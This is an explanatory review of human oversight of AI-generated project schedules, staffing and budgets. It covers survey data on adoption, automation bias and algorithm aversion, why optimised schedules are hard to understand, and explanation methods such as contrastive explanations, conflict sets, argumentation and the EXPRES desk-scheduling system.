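# Human oversight of AI-generated project plans: can managers understand, challenge and override scheduling and resource decisions?

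## What does it mean for a manager to oversee a plan made by AI?

A project plan sets out what work a project involves, who will do it, when, and at what cost. Managers have drawn up plans with software for decades, but for most of that time they entered the tasks and durations, and the software calculated the dates. Newer systems propose the durations, the staffing or the entire plan, and human oversight is the manager's job of approving, questioning or changing the proposal. An AI-made plan here means a schedule, staffing allocation or budget that software proposes by predicting, optimising or generating text, for a person to approve.

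The profession has already decided that people should be responsible for plans made by AI. The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body, released a standard for the use of AI in project work on 9 June 2026. PMI (2026) calls it the first published global standard of its kind and stresses "human-in-the-loop" oversight at every stage, which means that people review the system's output or make the decision themselves. Writing from inside PMI, Walch (2026) explains in *The New AI Standard* that AI can inform a decision, but people have to interpret the output and stay accountable for what follows. Whether a manager with forty approvals waiting can tell a good plan from a bad one is a harder, factual question.

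### The systems behind the plan

Three kinds of system produce these plans. A predictive model uses past records to estimate a quantity, such as how many customers will come on Saturday, how long a task will take or what it will cost. A solver searches for the plan that minimises or maximises a chosen quantity, called the objective, such as the finish date or the labour cost. The plan must also satisfy a set of rules, called constraints, such as the order of tasks, working hours and the number of people available. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request. Given a one-page brief, it can draft a whole plan with tasks, dates and a budget, and it may do this without running a search or fitting a forecast.

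All three appear in research on project scheduling, some far more often than others. Khan (2025) reviewed 66 studies from 2015 to 2024 in a master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Project Scheduling Management*, and counted 70 distinct techniques. Search methods dominated, especially genetic algorithms, which keep a pool of candidate schedules, combine the better ones and drop the worse. Construction accounted for 62% of the applications. Only a third of the studies ran experimental tests with real-world data, so the literature contains many techniques but much less evidence that any of them works on a live project.

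Khan also found that hybrids of several methods did better than single ones, and in practice firms often chain the systems together. In an office refit, for example, a predictive model trained on the contractor's earlier jobs estimates that the electrical work will take 480 hours. The programme allows four weeks, so the job needs three electricians working 40 hours a week each. A solver then chooses the three electricians and the days they work. Its constraints are that the wiring comes after the wall frames and before the plaster, and that nobody works on two sites at once. Its objective is the earliest finish date. A language model may write the summary the manager reads. In a shop, the same chain predicts customer numbers, converts them to staff hours and assigns those hours to named staff in a roster.

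Now suppose that the building has old cabling that none of the earlier jobs had, so the work will take 640 hours and need four electricians. The solver correctly found the best arrangement for a 480-hour job, but the estimate was wrong. Khan writes that duration estimates set the bounds within which every later scheduling decision operates. An error in the estimate therefore carries through to the final plan. The manager sees three names and some dates, but the 480-hour estimate may not be on the screen. This is one of several sources of opacity, which means that the person responsible cannot tell why the system proposed this plan and not another.

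### How far project managers use AI

Surveys show that the use of AI in project management is growing, but they differ widely on how far it has spread. In a Censuswide poll of 1,000 project professionals for the Association for Project Management (APM), a British professional body, 70% said their organisation used AI, up from 36% in 2023 (*AI use in Project Management nearly doubles in just two years*, 2025). In construction, the share rose from 15% to 75%. In April 2026, APM published a further survey of 1,000 professionals in the United Kingdom, 27% of whom described AI as fully embedded in their workflows. The shares were modest for the uses closest to planning: 25% for predicting project outcomes, 21% for resource allocation and 18% for task scheduling. APM does not make clear whether these are shares of all respondents or only of those who use AI.

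*AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) analysed 1,883 responses that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) gathered from construction professionals worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. About two-thirds used AI in some part of their work, but 39% were only running early pilots, 19% used it regularly in specific processes, and about 4% reported wide or full integration. Less than 1% reported full integration across the organisation, whereas 28% of the construction professionals in APM's 2026 survey called AI fully embedded.

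Some of that gap comes from wording, since APM's figure covers respondents' own workflows and RICS asked about the organisation. Geography does not help explain it, because APM surveyed the United Kingdom, which Storey and colleagues found to be the most cautious region. The RICS figures look like the safer guide, because respondents could choose from several steps between no use and full use, and most chose the lower steps.

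Project professionals mostly use AI for tasks other than planning in the narrow sense. In PMI figures from October 2026, reported second-hand in the Brazilian business magazine Exame's article *85% usam IA na gestão de projetos, indica pesquisa* (2026), research and analysis came first at 77%, followed by documents at 69% and identifying risks and opportunities at 53%. For *Artificial Intelligence in Technical Project Management*, Aschenbrenner (2026) collected 26 incidents from five project managers in fields such as information technology and cybersecurity, and found that they used AI mainly for documentation, data analysis, idea generation and preparing decisions. The sample was very small, the managers relied on memory, and Aschenbrenner did not test whether they could spot a faulty schedule.

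Direct evidence on project managers is largely limited to interviews and surveys. The strongest field evidence comes from retail and logistics, where managers receive similar recommendations every week and researchers can count what happens to them. Projects are less repetitive, and their results take longer to appear. A finding about shop rosters may well hold for a building site, but each inference of this kind needs its own justification.

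### Understanding, challenging and overriding

Overseeing a plan takes three separate abilities. In the refit, the manager understands the plan if she can tell that it calls for three electricians because there are 480 hours of work, and roughly what would raise that number to four. She challenges it when she asks a question or makes a counter-proposal and gets an answer. For example, she might ask how the finish date would change with a fourth electrician, or if the wiring started a week later. She overrides the plan when she changes or rejects the recommendation.

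A system can let a manager understand, challenge or override a plan without letting her do the other two. An edit box lets her override a number even if she has no idea where it came from. She may also understand a plan very well but have no way to test an alternative. Her override is then partly a guess, because changing one part of a plan affects others. For example, adding a fourth electrician to one site leaves another site with one fewer.

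Of understanding, challenging and overriding a plan, challenging gets the least attention. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a *Management Science* article that surveys 39 papers on how people and algorithms decide together, describes the usual arrangement as a recommendation that a person can accept, adjust or reject. That description does not include questioning the recommendation. In one case the article reports, Lian and colleagues (2025) worked with the San Francisco Unified School District on new school start times. They gave policymakers tools to explore thousands of near-optimal schedules, with immediate feedback as they weighed transport costs against policy rules and the wishes of those affected. The district adopted a new schedule and saved $5 million a year. This was a single public decision made with researchers at hand, unlike a site manager's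 weekly approvals, but it shows that people can question an optimised schedule if they have the tools to do so.

### How much authority the software holds

The same plan can bind a manager to different degrees. At the weakest level, it is advice, and nothing happens until she acts on it. At the next, it is a default that takes effect unless she changes it. The strongest level is hard enforcement, where the software limits or blocks managers' overrides. For example, it might reject any change above a fixed number of hours or hold it until someone more senior approves it.

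These levels change the effect of doing nothing. A manager who never opens the message has in effect rejected a plan offered as advice, but has approved one that applies by default. A high approval rate under a default therefore counts plans that managers never read along with those they considered and agreed to. Under hard enforcement, the rate may reflect little more than what the software allowed.

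PMI's standard has a scale for the kind of help AI gives. Pirozzi (2026), in *On the First Global Standard for AI in PM*, a letter to the editor of *PM World Journal*, describes it as a continuum of automation, assistance and augmentation, running from the automation of routine tasks to the full extension of human capability. Advice, default and enforcement instead describe whose decision stands when the manager disagrees or stays silent. A firm needs to settle this as well as the kind of help AI gives.

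A plan's formal authority can also differ from its authority in practice. Walch describes two teams in one organisation, one of which treats AI outputs as recommendations while the other may assume that they are complete. Both teams formally receive advice, but in the second it becomes the default without anyone having decided that it should. She recommends specifying in advance when a person must decide and where doubtful outputs should go.

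### Following too much and following too little

Research on oversight describes two opposite failings. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it misses, despite evidence against it. A manager who approves three electricians despite having seen the old cabling has followed bad advice. Omissions matter in plans because a manager may fail to notice that a safety inspection is missing when nothing on the screen alerts her to it. One respondent to the RICS survey feared that newly qualified colleagues were already "implementing and blindly trusting" AI. This single comment illustrates the worry but doesn't show how common the problem is.

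Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Overconfidence is one cause. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an online hiring study by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) with 754 managers. When the managers received feedback on how well they had picked candidates, the share who handed the decision to the algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. But rejecting an algorithm's advice does not prove aversion, because people also deviate when they believe that the algorithm leaves out relevant costs or facts, and sometimes they are right. Relevant facts that the manager knows and the system does not, such as the state of the cabling, are called private information.

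Appropriate reliance means accepting sound recommendations and rejecting flawed ones, which requires judging each case rather than applying a fixed level of trust. The same article describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), who ran three experiments on demand prediction. They found that people tend to take a constant weighted average of their own estimate and the algorithm's, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. In the refit example, if the model predicts 480 hours and the manager thinks 640, weighting the two equally gives 560. This habit can lead her to defer too much or too little. If she has seen the old cabling, 560 is too low and she has deferred too much. If she merely had a gloomy feeling and the model was right, 560 is too high and she has deferred too little.

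### Why an override rate says little

Firms can easily measure the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that managers change or reject. But they cannot safely infer rubber-stamping from a low rate, or vigilance or stubbornness from a high one, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed, and that overriding a recommendation corrects it if it was flawed but spoils it if it was sound. Two managers each override 20 recommendations.

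| | Flawed ones overridden | Sound ones overridden | Override rate | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | 16 | 4 | 20% | 92 |
| Second manager | 4 | 16 | 20% | 68 |
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80 |

The number of good decisions equals the sound recommendations, plus the flawed ones overridden, minus the sound ones overridden. For the first manager that is 80 + 16 − 4 = 92, and for the second 80 + 4 − 16 = 68. Approving everything unread would give 80, which is 12 fewer than the first manager's total and 12 more than the second's. The second manager does only as well as chance, because 20 recommendations picked at random from the hundred would include, on average, 4 flawed ones and 16 sound ones. With an override rate of 20%, the number of good decisions can range from 60, if every overridden recommendation is sound, to 100, if every one is flawed.

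A rate of zero is slightly more informative, because it fixes the result at 80 whatever the manager understood. Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the same is true of real decisions, where a person and an algorithm that never disagree can do no better together than the algorithm alone. In their field experiment on loan evaluations, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also discusses, the gain from collaboration grew when evaluators used signs of inconsistency in the algorithm's output to decide when to override it.

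The example makes three simplifying assumptions. It treats all errors as equally serious, although one missed inspection can do more harm than a dozen poor rosters. It assumes that an override fully corrects a flawed plan, although a manager who rightly rejects three electricians may still wrongly ask for six. It also assumes that someone knows which 20 recommendations were flawed. A retailer with hundreds of shops can estimate this by comparing shops that followed the advice with shops that did not. But the refit happens only once, with either three electricians or four, so nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

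## Why is an AI-made schedule hard to understand?

An AI-made schedule can be hard to understand for several reasons, and more disclosure would remove only some of them. A vendor may keep its method secret, or the software may balance cost against staff wishes using numbers that the manager never sees. Showing her the method or the numbers would help her understand more. But she can have every number in front of her and still be unable to tell why one task comes before another, even in a project of four tasks.

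### One specialist and two jobs

Suppose two jobs share a specialist. In the first job, the specialist spends 2 days on task A, and then other staff spend 6 days on task B. In the second, the specialist spends 4 days on task C, and then a different crew spends 1 day on task D. The specialist must finish one task before starting the other, so the only decision is whether to do A or C first.

| Order | Specialist | Task B | Task D | Project ends |
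|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | A on days 1–2, C on days 3–6 | days 3–8 | day 7 | day 8 |
| C first | C on days 1–4, A on days 5–6 | days 7–12 | day 5 | day 12 |

Putting A first ends the project four days sooner, but the specialist's calendar does not show why, because the specialist works six days in either order. The reason is B, which takes six days and does not use the specialist. If A goes first, the other staff can work on B while the specialist is busy with C, but if C goes first, they have to wait until day 7 to start B. The order does not depend on A being shorter, though a manager might guess that it does.

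In any project with this structure, the specialist should begin with the job that has the longer follow-on task. If B took 1 day and D took 6, the specialist should do C first, and the project would end on day 10 rather than day 12. So a new estimate for a crew the specialist never works with can reverse the order of the specialist's jobs.

The manager already has the durations, the task order and the staffing, so more disclosure would not help her understand the schedule. She needs an explanation that compares two complete plans.

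The rule about follow-on tasks works for any number of two-step jobs when there is a single specialist. But most projects share several people and machines, and a task may have to wait for several others. No known simple rule finds the best order in every such case, so the manager would have to compare complete plans. Twenty tasks that need the same crane can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, and a computer that tried a billion a second would take 77 years to get through them. A plan with hundreds of tasks contains many such queues, each affecting the others, so nobody can check it by hand as they could the four tasks in the table above.

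### Feasible plans and optimal plans

A manager can still check part of a large plan. *Two Communities, One Problem* (Cohen, Kress and colleagues, 2026) defines a feasible schedule as one that respects the order of tasks and never uses more of a resource than is available. A feasible schedule is optimal if no other feasible schedule ends sooner. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)* (2018) gives a separate test of whether a schedule respects fixed decisions, such as ruling out a nurse for a job because they lack the skills.

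Checking feasibility is usually easy. It involves comparing the start of each task with the end of the tasks before it, and adding up the daily demand for each resource. A plan with 300 tasks, 500 links between them, ten resources and 200 working days requires 500 comparisons and 2,000 totals, which a spreadsheet can do in a moment. The check covers only the constraints that someone entered, so a plan can pass it and still lack a safety inspection.

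Proving that a plan is optimal requires ruling out every better plan. This is easy in the four-task example because B must follow A and together they take 8 days, so no plan can finish before day 8. This limit is called a lower bound. The plan with A first finishes on day 8, so it is optimal.

Now suppose that B and D both take 6 days. The longest chain, C followed by D, takes 10 days, but the best plan takes 12. Someone who knew only the length of the chain could not tell whether an 11-day plan was possible. It is impossible because the specialist is busy for six days and a six-day task follows whichever of those jobs comes last. Ruling out shorter plans for a large project may take an enormous number of such arguments.

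The resource-constrained project scheduling problem is to find the shortest schedule when tasks have a fixed order and resources are limited. Blazewicz and colleagues (1983), whom Cohen and colleagues cite, showed that it is NP-hard in the strong sense. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. "In the strong sense" means that the problem remains hard even if all the durations and capacities are small numbers. According to *Precedence-constrained scheduling problems parameterized by partial order width* (2016), the problem is still hard in this sense with only two identical machines and tasks that form simple chains.

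The theorem concerns the worst case, and software solves many projects quickly. Difficulty depends largely on how many tasks can run in parallel. Coelho, Vanhoucke and Amaro, in *A new tool for analysing and reporting solutions for the RCPSP*, analysed a very large set of artificial 30-task projects and counted a project as hard if an established exact method could not solve it within a second. Of the projects with the most parallel tasks, 54% were hard, compared with almost none of those in which tasks mostly ran one after another. They also assembled 623 projects of 20 to 30 tasks that their software could not solve to optimality in 20 hours each. These projects show that a small project can be very hard, but not how often this happens, because they were chosen for their difficulty.

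Researchers have worked on a standard library of test projects since the 1990s, and they still do not know the best schedule for many of the larger ones. All 480 projects with 30 tasks have a proven optimum, but Coelho and colleagues listed 290 of the 600 projects with 120 tasks as having none. In *Reinforcement Learning for Search Tree Size Minimization in Constraint Programming*, Heinz, Vilím and Hanzálek (2025) ran an improved solver for 15 minutes on each of the 393 projects with 60, 90 or 120 tasks that still had no proven optimum. The solver raised the best known lower bound on project length for 226 of them but proved the optimum for only 3. *A hybrid heuristic algorithm for the resource-constrained project scheduling problem* (2025) reported shorter schedules than any found before for more than 50 of the 120-task projects. If specialists can miss better schedules for decades, a manager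 is unlikely to spot one when approving a plan.

Scheduling software may find the best plan without being able to establish how good it is. In one test by Cohen and colleagues, a program ran out of time on 40 of the 480 projects with 30 tasks. For 13 of those 40, it had already found an optimal schedule but could not prove that it was optimal. The program was deliberately basic, and another method in the same study proved optimality for all 480 projects.

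Disclosure can help a little here, because many solvers can report a lower bound on the finish date. If the plan ends on day 100 and the bound is day 97, the manager knows that no other plan can save more than three days, although she has to take the bound on trust.

### Plans with equal or nearly equal scores

Some scheduling choices have no reason behind them. In the original example, if A goes first, D ends on day 7 and the project ends on day 8, so the specialist could start C on day 3 or day 4 without delaying anything. If the objective is only the finish date, both plans have the same score. Such ties are common in rosters because two electricians with the same skills and pay can often swap shifts without changing the total.

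Scheduling software often breaks ties by rules that have nothing to do with the work. When two partial schedules look equally promising, the programs that Cohen and colleagues tested continue with the one that has advanced further in time or, if they are still tied, the one generated first. The search method that Heinz and colleagues improved picks at random between choices with equal ratings. A solver that chooses at random can therefore produce different plans from the same data each time it runs.

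Plans are unstable when two options are nearly tied. If B and D both take 6 days, the project ends on day 12 in either order. If the estimate for D rises to 7 days, C should go first, because that order still ends on day 12 and the other ends on day 13. If the estimate for B rises instead, A should go first. A one-day change in either estimate can therefore determine the specialist's schedule for the whole week, even though the other order would delay the project by only one day. A manager who sees the roster reshuffled overnight may well suspect that something major has changed.

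Software could tell a manager that two plans are tied, so she would know she can choose either. But the next update could still reshuffle the roster, and she still couldn't find out why the software picked one plan over the other, because there was no reason for the choice.

### Weights and trade secrets

A plan usually has to serve several goals, and the objective needs weights to combine them. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, built a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan to lower a total penalty for overstaffing, understaffing and breaches of the scheduling rules. Any such penalty depends on the weight given to each fault.

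Suppose a roster gets 10 penalty points for each hour the ward is one nurse short and 2 for each refused day-off request. A solver will then refuse four requests (8 points) to avoid one short hour, but not six (12 points). The ward manager sees a full roster and four refused requests. Unless someone shows her the penalty points, she cannot tell whether a setting or a legal requirement caused the refusals.

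Disclosing the weights would largely solve this problem, because the list is often short and a manager can disagree with it. She might say that a refused request should count 5 points, so that two refusals are as bad as one understaffed hour. She still could not predict from the weights alone whose request the software would refuse, because that also depends on the rest of the roster.

Vendors may also treat their models, data and settings as trade secrets. Even when these are disclosed, they can be hard to understand. Cohen and colleagues published all their code and data so that other researchers can repeat the tests, but a site manager still could not use them to check a schedule by hand. Even customers who are happy with a commercial product may know little about it. For example, Heinz and colleagues remark that users of IBM's solver CP Optimizer may not notice the algorithm that often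 proves its schedules optimal.

### Forecasts that nobody can follow

The plan may also rest on a forecast that is itself hard to understand, although a simple forecast can be clear. For example, if a contractor allows 4 hours for each socket and 40 for each floor, an office refit with 100 sockets on two floors needs 480 hours of electrical work. A manager can follow this calculation and see at once that it leaves out old cabling.

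The ward prototype instead uses a neural network to forecast care demand and staff absences for each hour of the next 30 days. The network passes its inputs through several layers of calculation, each of which combines and transforms the results of the one before, so the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. A school holiday might raise the predicted absences on a Monday in July but barely change them on a Tuesday in March. The network may have no single number that a manager could look up as the effect of a holiday.

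Even if the manager could see every number in the network, she would not know why it made its forecast. The same is true of language models, which contain far more numbers. *Assessing the Transparency and Explainability of AI Algorithms in Planning and Scheduling* (Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues, 2023), a review of 28 sources, cites a warning from Gunning and Aha (2019) that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. There can be exceptions, so a firm should first test whether a simple formula predicts its own jobs nearly as well.

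### Facts that the software does not have

Some plans puzzle managers because the software lacks information that the managers have. Mahmoudi Moghaddam (2026) interviewed ten construction project managers in Finland for a master's thesis, *A Trust-Based Framework for Explainable AI in Project Management Information Systems*. One described a system that recommended speeding up concrete pours because of the weather forecast, but the manager knew that a local event would close the access road that week. Others mentioned materials that had not arrived, community concerns and relationships with clients.

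*AI in Scheduling*, Shahsavand's article for a construction consultancy, gives the example of software that assumes twice as many workers will do twice as much work. By that arithmetic, six electricians would finish the 480 hours of the refit in two weeks, but they will take longer if only four can fit into the ceiling space at once. The article offers professional opinion rather than data, but the managers in Finland reported the same kind of gap.

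Explaining the system's method cannot supply a fact that the system never had. A list of the inputs would help more, because the manager could notice that road closures are missing. She would then have to supply that information herself, and the software would need a way to use it.

### What managers say they cannot see

The managers whom Mahmoudi Moghaddam interviewed most often said they distrust a system when it gives no reasons for its outputs. They made 26 remarks about this, 18 about conflicts with site conditions and 18 about past errors. Of their remarks about what they would like to see, 24 were about the main factors behind a recommendation and 20 about the system's confidence in it. One manager wanted the factors "with weights". Others asked for charts, more detail on demand, the source of the data and comparisons with similar projects.

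These figures count remarks rather than people, so interviewees who talked more have more influence on the results. Two of the ten managers made 46 of the 98 remarks about what builds trust. All ten already had some experience with AI tools, and the thesis relies on their own accounts of their decisions rather than on observation.

The hospital study supports the same conclusion and also tested what people understood. Rollwagen and colleagues observed four nurses and 12 ward managers or their assistants. Nine of the 16 wanted to know the reasons for the forecast, and one asked why the system had picked out 5 January. Participants were good at finding the days when the ward needed more or fewer staff, scoring about 0.95 out of 1 on average.

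Participants did much worse when the researchers added a display of the forecast's uncertainty, which many managers ask for. The display was a shaded band around the forecast line, and a wider band meant more uncertainty. Many participants looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even though a note explained how to read it. Their average scores for picking out the most and least certain days ranged from 0.28 to 0.50. They were also less confident in their own decisions with the band (3.9 on a seven-point scale) than without it (5.0). The study was small, the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, and they note that people in some earlier studies read such bands without trouble. Even so, a firm cannot assume that managers who ask for a measure of confidence will understand it.

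None of the information that the managers in Finland asked for would show whether a better plan exists. Several of them instead judged a recommendation by how well it matched their experience. This is a sensible way to catch a missing road closure, but it can fail when the reason for a recommendation is how the tasks affect one another. A manager who always schedules the specialist's longest task first would distrust the plan that starts with A, and would lose four days by changing it. Another interviewee investigated surprising suggestions and often found factors they had not considered. This is a better habit, but it takes time and works only if the manager knows to look beyond the specialist to the crew on task B.

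## How can software explain a schedule or a staffing decision?

Haid, Tran and Fottner (2025), in *Explainability in AI-Based Scheduling*, worked with a solver that assigns production and logistics workers to shifts according to the workers' preferences. They tried to explain its schedules by showing how it arrived at them, but gave up because the steps were too long and complicated for a lay user. They saw no value in a simplified account either. A solver may discard millions of partial plans, and a manager would not learn from a list of them why the specialist should start with task A.

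Other methods explain the finished plan rather than the search that produced it. The manager asks a specific question, and the software answers it using the same tasks, rules and objective that the solver used. This makes a faithful explanation possible, meaning one that states what determined the plan. Software can also produce a fluent explanation without using the solver's data, and a manager may not be able to tell the difference.

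### Comparing the plan with the manager's alternative

A contrastive explanation answers "why this plan and not that one?" by comparing the two. In the four-task project, the specialist does A before C, and a manager might ask, "Why not C first?" The software adds a rule that C must finish before A starts, keeps everything else the same and solves the problem again. The explanation is that the best plan with C first ends on day 12 instead of day 8, because the other staff could not start B until day 7.

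To judge the manager's idea fairly, the software has to solve the problem again and compare its original plan with the best plan that has C first. Simply swapping the two tasks in the calendar could make her idea look worse than it is, because in a larger project, putting C first might make it worth moving other people as well.

Managers do not phrase their questions as constraints, so someone has to define how to translate them. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives formal translations for a set of questions drawn from a user study. Users may ask why an action is or is not in the plan, why the plan uses one action rather than another, why two actions come in a certain order, or why an action does not happen within a certain period. The method turns each question into a restriction on the planning problem. It assumes that the user already knows the plan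 and the rules behind it, which is a lot to ask of a manager whose plan has hundreds of tasks.

The second solution can be as good as the first, or better. If the manager asks why C starts on day 3 and not day 4, the answer is that it makes no difference, because the two plans tie. Her alternative may beat the recommended plan if the solver ran out of time before it found the best one. Solving again can take as long as solving the first time, which is a drawback for a manager who wants an answer during a meeting.

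### Finding the rules that conflict

"Four days later" shows how much an alternative would delay the project, but in a big project the two plans may differ in dozens of places and the cause of the delay may be hard to see. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, look for the cause directly. Their software checks whether any plan could have C first and still end by day 8, rather than searching for the best plan with C first. If no such plan exists, it looks for a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which cannot all be met together but can be if any one of them is dropped.

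In the example, the set has three members: C finishes before A starts, B starts after A finishes, and the project ends by day 8. The first two need 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 days, so the third is impossible. D is not in the set, so the manager can see that it has no part in the answer.

The finish date belongs to this set because putting C first is possible but slower. When the conflict does not involve the objective, the request is impossible even if a worse result is acceptable. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of a six-semester degree, starting in autumn, in which a student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4. Two later courses require it and run only in spring, so the student could not take either before semester 6. A compulsory operating systems course requires one of those two and runs only in autumn, but there is no autumn semester after semester 6. The software found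 this conflict between the student's request and a set of eight rules.

The same method can also explain why no valid plan exists. Suppose the contractor in the office refit has only two electricians. In four 40-hour weeks they can work 320 hours, but the job needs 480. The conflict involves the hours of work, the number of electricians, the length of the working week and the deadline. The order of the wall frames, wiring and plaster is not part of the conflict. The manager can resolve it by hiring a third electrician or extending the deadline to six weeks.

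One simple way to find such a set is to remove the constraints one at a time. If the others still conflict, the software leaves that constraint out. Otherwise, it puts it back. The constraints that remain form a minimal set. But a plan can contain several separate conflicts, so a manager who fixes one may then find another. Finding the smallest conflict can also be very slow. Lera-Leri and colleagues used the commercial solver CPLEX, which quickly finds one minimal set that, in their experience, is usually the smallest.

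*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that explains why the Perseverance rover's scheduler left an activity out. The scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves one already placed, because the rover's computer is too slow to revise earlier placements. Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in the priority order at which the activity no longer fits. It then works out which times each of the activity's constraints allows. If no time satisfies them all, it checks the constraints singly, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest group that rules out every time. In realistic plans, no group had more than three constraints.

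For example, a science planner might learn that an activity's permitted window closes before the activity it has to follow has ended. She can then widen the window or move the earlier activity. If the battery would run too low, she can list the activities that used energy before that point, with the largest users first. However, an activity that the scheduler fails to place may still be possible, because the scheduler never goes back to change earlier placements and a different arrangement might have fitted everything in.

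The planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions during its development, and in most cases they could see from its notes what to change. Some of the terms were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling, and Agrawal and colleagues expected new users to need in-depth training. The tool's developers collected this feedback informally before the rover landed, and they gave no counts. Still, the users were professional planners working with realistic plans, and most explanation methods have not been tested with such users and plans.

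### Testing a schedule with arguments

Sometimes a manager has her own complete schedule and wants to know what is wrong with it. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with formal argumentation, which represents a dispute as a set of claims, some of which attack others. In the paper, each claim assigns a job to a nurse, such as "nurse 1 does job 2", and two claims attack each other if they assign the same job to different nurses.

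A schedule is a selection of these claims. It is feasible if no selected claim attacks another and the selected claims attack every claim left out. The first condition rules out assigning two nurses to a job, and the second rules out assigning none, because no selected claim would then attack the claims about that job. If a schedule is infeasible, the attack between selected claims, or the missing attack on a claim left out, identifies the fault, and a template turns it into a sentence such as "job 2 is not scheduled".

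To test efficiency, the software adjusts the attacks to reflect possible improvements. In one of the paper's examples, jobs 1 and 3 each take one unit of time and job 2 takes two. Nurse 1 has jobs 1 and 2 and finishes after three units, while nurse 2 has only job 3 and finishes after one. Moving job 1 to nurse 2 would let both finish after two. The software therefore removes the attack that kept job 1 with nurse 1, the schedule fails the test, and the manager reads that moving job 1 to nurse 2 would shorten the longest shift.

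Fixed decisions work in a similar way. If nurse 2 is not qualified for job 2, the software makes the claim "nurse 2 does job 2" attack itself, so no acceptable schedule can include it. If nurse 1 must do job 1, the software removes every attack on that claim, so an acceptable schedule has to include it.

Čyras and colleagues prove that the method produces an explanation of a fault exactly when the schedule has that fault. They also prove that the computation stays manageable, growing at most with the square of the number of jobs times the square of the number of nurses. Doubling both numbers therefore makes this upper limit about 16 times as large.

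These guarantees apply to a limited definition of efficiency. A schedule counts as efficient if the manager cannot improve it by moving one job from the busiest nurse to another nurse or by swapping one job between them. Every optimal schedule passes this test, but some poor ones do too. Suppose nurse 1 has two three-hour jobs and nurse 2 has four one-hour jobs, so they work six hours and four. Moving a three-hour job would leave nurse 2 with seven hours, and swapping it for a one-hour job would leave nurse 2 with six. But exchanging one three-hour job for two one-hour jobs would give each nurse five hours. The original schedule would therefore count as efficient even though its longest shift could be an hour shorter.

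Čyras and colleagues chose the weaker test because no method can quickly explain why any given schedule is optimal if, as computer scientists believe, NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly. Their framework also assumes that jobs can be done in any order, so it could not represent the specialist's project, where B has to wait for A.

### Explaining a refusal to staff

The person who needs an explanation may be an employee who did not get the shift she wanted. In *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules*, Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues (2022) describe EXPRES, a system they built to provide such explanations and tried at the bank J.P. Morgan. The bank had too few desks when staff returned to the office during the pandemic, and it ranked their wishes in order of importance: a minimum number of office days, meetings, days with a working group and a preferred weekday.

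In one example, Edith wants to know why she did not get a desk on Thursday. For each of the five people who did, EXPRES finds one of their wishes that the schedule satisfied and that ranks at least as high as hers. Three needed Thursday to reach their minimum number of days, one had a meeting and one was there with a working group. When several reasons would do, EXPRES picks the highest-ranking ones. This took under half a second on average, even in simulations with 50 employees.

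EXPRES explains the existing schedule without solving the problem again, so its answer does not rule out an equally good schedule in which Edith gets her Thursday and someone else loses a preferred day. In simulations with ten employees, EXPRES could produce an average of about 20 different explanations per refusal. Pozanco and colleagues see this as useful because the system could mention a colleague's working group and keep a confidential meeting private. But the stated reason is then one of several that fit the bank's ranking, and it may not be what determined the solver's decision.

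EXPRES found no explanation in about 35% of the ten-person cases where someone was refused their minimum number of days. It can only cite wishes that the schedule satisfied, and the tightest schedules satisfied too few. The bank ranked the wish for a minimum number of days highest, so these are probably the refusals that employees would most want explained.

Pozanco and colleagues also ran two small studies with the bank's staff. In the first, ten people who had made schedules with the bank's tool wrote explanations for two refusals. They took about three minutes for each, and none accounted properly for every desk. In the second, 28 employees each saw six explanations per refusal, three by EXPRES and three by colleagues, and chose the three most satisfying. They chose EXPRES's explanations for 55 of their 84 choices in one scenario and 51 in the other, where an even split would be 42.

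In both scenarios, the most popular human explanation was also the vaguest. It gave little more than the fact that too many people had asked for the same day, but employees still preferred it to one of the three EXPRES explanations. They were judging how satisfying each explanation was, and a vague explanation can satisfy people without giving them much information.

### Changing the facts

While a contrastive explanation compares different plans under the same facts, a counterfactual explanation shows the manager which facts would have to be different for another plan to be better. In the specialist example, putting C first would be as good as putting A first if B took 1 day instead of 6, or if D took 6 days instead of 1. This shows the manager how wrong an estimate can be before the order should change.

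The software can find such thresholds by varying one number and solving again, but a plan may have hundreds of estimates to vary, alone and in combination. The software also has to choose changes that make sense, because a manager gains nothing from hearing that another plan would be better if she had 40 electricians. Powell and Riccardi (2025), in *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems*, cite Keane and colleagues (2021), who criticize research on counterfactuals for, among other things, neglecting users and testing plausibility poorly. Powell and Riccardi leave applying counterfactuals to scheduling for future work.

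A simpler option is to let people change the inputs themselves. After Haid and colleagues gave up on explaining the solver's steps, they built a website with a what-if section, where a worker can change her availability or job preferences and see the new shift plan beside the old one. The site also shows when no valid plan exists and lets her look through the good plans when there are several. Its other three parts are an illustrated introduction, a game in which users try to make a shift plan by hand, and a set of questions and answers with a quiz.

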